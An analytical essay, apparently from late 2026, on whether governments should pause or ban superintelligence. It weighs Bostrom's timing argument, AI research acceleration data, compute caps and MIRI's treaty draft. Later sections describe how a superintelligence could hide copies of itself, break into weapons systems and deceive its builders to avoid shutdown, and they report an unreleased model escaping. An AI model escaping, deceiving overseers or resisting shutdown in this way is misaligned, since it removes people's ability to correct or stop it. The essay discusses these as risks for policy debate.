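The resistance could also be a mistake. Its critics usually say that China would win the race, or that a ban would deprive people of new medicines. Bostrom has quantified the second objection. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people afraid of the technology, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that building it is more like having risky surgery for a fatal condition, in this case old age, than like playing Russian roulette.

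He counts only the interests of people who are now alive. In his simplest case, people have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence worked as hoped and cured ageing, they might keep the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it went wrong, everyone would die at once. Building it increases the average person's life expectancy if

(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40,

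where *P* is the chance of disaster. That is true whenever *P* is below about 97 per cent.

This number compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Most people who want to slow down are asking for a delay, and the same reasoning can support them. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent today, waiting a year means that 0.75 per cent of people miss an 80 per cent chance of a very long life. That loss is worth accepting if the year's research lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

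That threshold depends on age. An 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year would agree to wait only if the risk fell by about 4 percentage points, so older and younger people could reasonably disagree.

Bostrom accepts that some delay can be worthwhile. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before using it fully, because by then researchers can study the system itself. He worries more about pauses that come too early or are badly managed.

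He also warns that a pause could become permanent. A department set up to ban superintelligence would employ people whose jobs depended on the ban, and a politician who lifted it would get the blame for anything that went wrong. Geoengineering and nuclear power show how restraint can reinforce itself in this way. On the same figures, a pause with a 10 per cent chance of never ending would have to lower the risk of disaster by roughly 9 percentage points to offset that chance.

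The weakest part of the argument is that it counts only people who are alive today. If future generations also matter, extinction is far worse than a delay. Bostrom made this point himself in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he estimated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. The newer paper sets that view aside to see what follows without it. The 1,400-year figure is also a guess about what a machine that nobody has built could do for medicine.

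Patients choose whether to have risky surgery, but a company that built a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, whether or not they consented. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll, 58 per cent of adults thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to. The respondents had seen both sides of Bostrom's wager, and only one in twenty wanted to develop it as fast as possible.

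Those who want a ban reply that the greater danger is acting too late. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The essay's title, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), implies that they will not always be able to. A legislature can repeal a mistaken ban, even if that takes decades and many people die in the meantime, but it may be impossible to undo the creation of a superintelligence.

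That reply works better for the Statement on Superintelligence than for the Sanders–Casar bill, because only the Statement specifies when the prohibition should end. A ban reviewed every few years, with public funding for the safety research that could end it, would address much of Bostrom's worry about a permanent ban. It would not help people who die during the ban but might have lived without it, and its supporters should acknowledge this.

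## Whether the point of no return has passed

When Miotti urges governments to prohibit superintelligence "while we still can", he assumes that the chance has not already gone. It may have gone for some purposes and not for others, because a point of no return depends on the target, the action people could take and the chance of success they would accept. There are three separate questions:

- Can people still prevent anyone from ever building a superintelligence?
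- Can they still control the pace at which AI becomes more capable?
- Can they still undo their dependence on AI?

A country that relies on AI too heavily to switch it off might still be able to forbid the next model, while a country that hardly uses AI might have no control over the pace of development because someone abroad is setting it.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so everyone who might build one could still decline to. No one can know in 2026 whether they will always decline, because that depends on future governments. A more useful question is whether people have time to set up controls that later governments could maintain, which depends mostly on how fast AI advances.

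Dependence on a technology is hard to measure until somebody tries to do without it. Suppose a country's hospitals let AI read every scan and stop training radiologists. After a year, their existing radiologists could resume the work. After twenty years, many would have retired, and training a new radiologist takes more than ten years. Chatbots came into wide use only four years ago, so most people who rely on AI at work have recently done the same work without it. The release of an open-weight model is harder to undo than a hospital's AI contract, which can be cancelled. Nobody can recall the copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whatever governments later think of it.

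A halt would not require people to give up the AI they already use. Dependence on AI makes a halt harder mainly because people who cannot work without it may vote against any limit on it.

### Losing influence before losing control

People usually imagine an AI takeover as the day on which machines start giving the orders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argues that this is the wrong date to plan around. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, proposes using the day on which those working to reduce the danger "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day could come years before any visible takeover, and he describes three ways it could happen:

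- A company has a superhuman AI that is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to.
- Many weaker AI systems run parts of the economy. They earn so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow them down.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government or company will take the danger seriously.

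None of these examples clearly describes the situation in December 2026. Amodei's rivals endorsed pacing within hours of his first essay, so they can still be persuaded, at least in what they say publicly. The trillions of dollars committed to data centres could produce the kind of opposition described in the second example, but they have not yet stopped Congress from considering limits. Most Americans still think AI is moving too fast, which would be unlikely if persuasive machines had captured public opinion.

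Kokotajlo's definition concerns one group's influence, and a government might still be able to act after campaigners had lost hope of persuading it. He also acknowledges that this influence might fade over several years, which would make any single date an approximation, and that the decline may already have begun.

### Why time may be short

Recursive self-improvement could leave people unable to control the pace of AI development, so the best evidence on whether the point of no return has passed is how much AI research AI can do. METR measures this with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6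 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend continued, they would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in nine or ten months and a working year (2,000 hours) in less than two years.

Some doublings of AI time horizons are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive and the recent part more impressive, because every doubling since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes.

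METR has also examined AI research inside Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can check only part of this because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

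OpenAI's figures also show an acceleration. The company published the "log-perplexity" of 13 models on text from its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The faster fall could reflect larger models, better data or better algorithms, so it does not by itself show that AI did the work. But OpenAI's acceleration makes Anthropic's harder to dismiss as peculiar to one company.

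METR's estimate brought some forecasts forward. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company that had one would rather keep it and have no human researchers than give it up and employ the best in the world. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, now expect one in 2027. They explicitly make an exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown, so even this forecast is of conditional inevitability. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano also calls for a pause, which suggests he doesn't think it is too late for one.

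### Why there may be more time

AI is still much worse at some parts of research than at programming. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

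Real work also differs from METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed the same and the doublings continued, AI would reach the extrapolated lengths on real work about 18 months late. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

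Estimates of how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI also differ. METR guessed about 80 per cent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50 per cent, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing power for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the loop depends heavily on hardware, and governments could slow it by limiting the computing power that companies use for research.

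Even full automation of AI research might not set off an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the necessary feedback loop into three links. More capable AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research despite a limited supply of chips for experiments, and the research has to make AI more capable still. Davidson thinks the recent evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first link but is less informative about the other two. A shortage of chips did not stop Anthropic's speed from roughly doubling, but it could still limit progress later. Davidson therefore calls an explosion "far from inevitable", but expects automation to make AI progress two or three times faster regardless.

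Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The median suggests there is plenty of time, but even a government that trusted Erdil over everyone else could not safely wait until 2029 if it wanted a 90 per cent chance of acting before such an explosion.

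The strongest reason to think the pace is still under human control is that governments know roughly where to look for the best AI, as long as it needs data centres too large to hide and chips from a few dozen plants. This argument does not depend on forecasts.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute cap

Governments can limit AI through its hardware only if dangerous systems still need a lot of it. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years, though computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

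Suppose a certain ability takes *N* operations to train today, the law caps training at *C* operations, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the ability takes *N*/*g*ᵗ operations. It fits under the cap once

*t* = log(*N*/*C*) / log *g*.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If the ability takes 10²⁶ operations now and the cap is 10²⁴, the compute required must fall by a factor of 100 to meet the cap. At the estimated rate, that would take about 2.6 years (log 100 / log 6), so anyone could legally train a system with that ability by the middle of 2029.

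A fixed cap would still help by delaying new abilities. Without it, companies could combine the better algorithms with ever larger training runs. An ability that takes 10²⁸ operations today would stay out of reach for about 5.1 years under the cap, but someone with enough chips might otherwise get there much sooner. The length of the delay depends on how fast the algorithms improve.

To keep the same ability out of reach for longer, governments would have to lower the cap sixfold every year. A cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² within 2.6 years, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. The alternative is to slow the research. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

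software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research computing⁰·⁴⁵.

If governments cut research computing to a tenth, progress would continue at 0.1⁰·⁴⁵, or about 35 per cent, of its former speed. A sixfold gain is about 2.6 doublings a year, and 35 per cent of that is 0.9 doublings, or a 1.9-fold gain. If they also cut research labour to a tenth, counting both people and AI, progress would continue at a tenth of its former speed, a gain of about 1.2-fold a year. The effect on the cap is large:

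| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a 10²⁶ run to shrink to 10²⁴ | Time to shrink to 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.9-fold (a tenth of the research computing) | 7.2 years | 14.3 years |
| 1.2-fold (a tenth of the computing and labour) | 25.3 years | 50.5 years |

The formula describes growing companies and may not hold for cuts this deep. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, and another such invention could use up years of the margin without warning. On the other hand, Davidson notes that some new algorithms may work only in very large training runs. If so, a cap would slow algorithmic progress too, and small runs would gain less than sixfold a year.

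A limit on computing doesn't account for improvements in algorithms, so OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that this measure covers only pretraining. Companies then improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. A model could become far better at science or programming this way without crossing the limit.

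Other proposals would lower the threshold or add measures. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, the company has recommended 10²⁵. At sixfold a year, this tenfold reduction offsets only about 1.3 years of progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how much of their research AI does, what they use their computing power for, and how well people oversee AI agents. These measures would show a government whether it was running out of time, but would not give it a way to stop AI development.

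### What an enforced halt would need

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction on the current course. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out in detail how governments could halt development. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join.

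Nobody could legally train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring. Below 10²², they would face no restrictions. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out retraining the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

**Control of chips.** Members would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and keep every large group of chips in monitored buildings. Outside those buildings, nobody could own a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check that the monitored chips were running existing models, not training forbidden ones.

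Members would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Specialised AI, such as software for self-driving cars, would remain legal.

To enforce the treaty, members would stop countries outside it from buying AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

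By a rough calculation, a cluster at the limit of 16 H100s would need about two years for a run of 10²⁴ operations and about 200 years for one of 10²⁶, assuming each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A single hidden cluster of that size is therefore not much of a threat today. But if efficiency improved sixfold a year, a run that now takes 200 years would take two by the middle of 2029. That is why the research limits are so important to the plan. Without them, MIRI warns, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

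Kokotajlo and others offer a different plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* describes as a policy route to delaying superintelligence. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the plan would let developers safely publish better algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. BackslashN fears that Anthropic's figures undermine this reasoning, because models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations are already at the frontier and smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic said only "most" of its models were below that level, so the strongest may have needed more. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, even a model that needed ten times as much would reach the same threshold only 1.3 years later.

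Governments that do not yet want a halt could still prepare for one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI calls the laws, institutions and equipment needed for a halt an "Off Switch", which would include a register of chips, ways to check what the chips are used for and a plan for emergencies. People who disagree about whether to halt could agree to build it. MIRI admits that a halt would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and is "not a complete strategy", because somebody still has to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

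MIRI wants governments to stop before anyone trains a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because such a model could keep improving algorithms after the limits on training took effect. If METR is right about Anthropic, such models may already exist. A treaty could still work, but it would also have to cover the use of existing models, making it more intrusive than one signed in 2023 would have been.

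### Cheating, surveillance and unwilling states

A country might hide chips or leave the treaty, and MIRI's monitoring mainly guards against hiding. Members would combine sales records, power use, inspections and informants to find existing chips, because each side would assume that the other was hiding some. They would be unlikely to find every chip, but the treaty does not depend on that, because a hundred hidden chips matter much less than a hundred thousand, at least while the research limits hold.

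Open withdrawal is a more serious problem, because the draft lets monitored data centres go on running. A data centre with chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁰ operations a second, so a country that expelled the inspectors could use it to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. Other countries would have to notice, agree on a response and carry it out in that time. MIRI acknowledges this danger and says that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild. It chose the weaker version so that people could go on using the AI they have. People's dependence on AI therefore affects how quickly a halt could collapse.

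The objection about surveillance applies even if everyone obeys the halt. Governments would monitor data centres, question researchers and decide which ideas people may pursue, and officials could abuse these powers. MIRI replies that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict weapons research, and that without a treaty as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a strong reply to people who think superintelligence is near, but those who expect it in 2080 would be accepting certain surveillance for a remote benefit. MIRI itself rates the risk of lasting authoritarian rule under a halt as medium.

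The biggest obstacle to a halt is that the states needed to enforce it do not want one. MIRI conceded in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough, and neither has called for a halt since. It estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Together they could put enormous pressure on everyone else, but threats may lead a government that expects an attack on its data centres to move them underground or strike first.

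MIRI responds that leaders would change their minds if they understood the risk. Some might, but others could understand it and still think that a rival's superintelligence would be worse. Under the draft, countries would exchange information first and adopt the full limits later. This makes agreement easier, but the stages take time. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after two years developers could do under a cap of 10²⁴ operations what takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ today.

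### Later chances to step in

Governments that do not act now may have later opportunities to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction and lose the ability to switch it off. The argument is that people could stop at any of these checkpoints. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the simplest version, "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues added that a superintelligence would try to keep people alive because it would need them to supply its power and chips.

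Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after superintelligence are close to worthless. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons systems and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to turn it off. It might also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage.

This is convincing for a superintelligence that has had time to prepare, but less so for the first few hours, when the system may have no copies elsewhere and its builders can still cut the power. But the builders would have to realise what they had made, and a system that planned well would have good reason not to alarm them. Richards's point about chips and power does not help much either, because a superintelligence that needed human workers could pay or deceive them without obeying them.

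The checkpoints before superintelligence are more useful, but people have to recognise them and then act together. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they will do either. Researchers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. If companies would not stop when the profits were small, the argument goes, they are unlikely to stop when the profits are huge. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the institute.)

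The events of 2026 complicate that conclusion. OpenAI paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped, and Anthropic later postponed pretraining for its next model. Companies evidently respond as the danger becomes more visible, even though profits have also grown. But both steps were brief and voluntary, and neither bound a competitor. The number of further warnings depends on how fast AI progresses. There could be several frightening but survivable incidents if AI takes ten years to go from today's level to superintelligence, but there may be none if it takes one year.

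Having many checkpoints also helps less if the same rivalry or blind spot could keep people from stopping at any of them. Suppose there are five, and people have an even chance of stopping at each. If the chances are independent, people will stop at one of the five about 97 per cent of the time. If a shared cause decides the outcome at all five, the chance is still 50 per cent. An Off Switch would not help officials recognise a danger, but it would give those who did a way of stopping that was ready to use.
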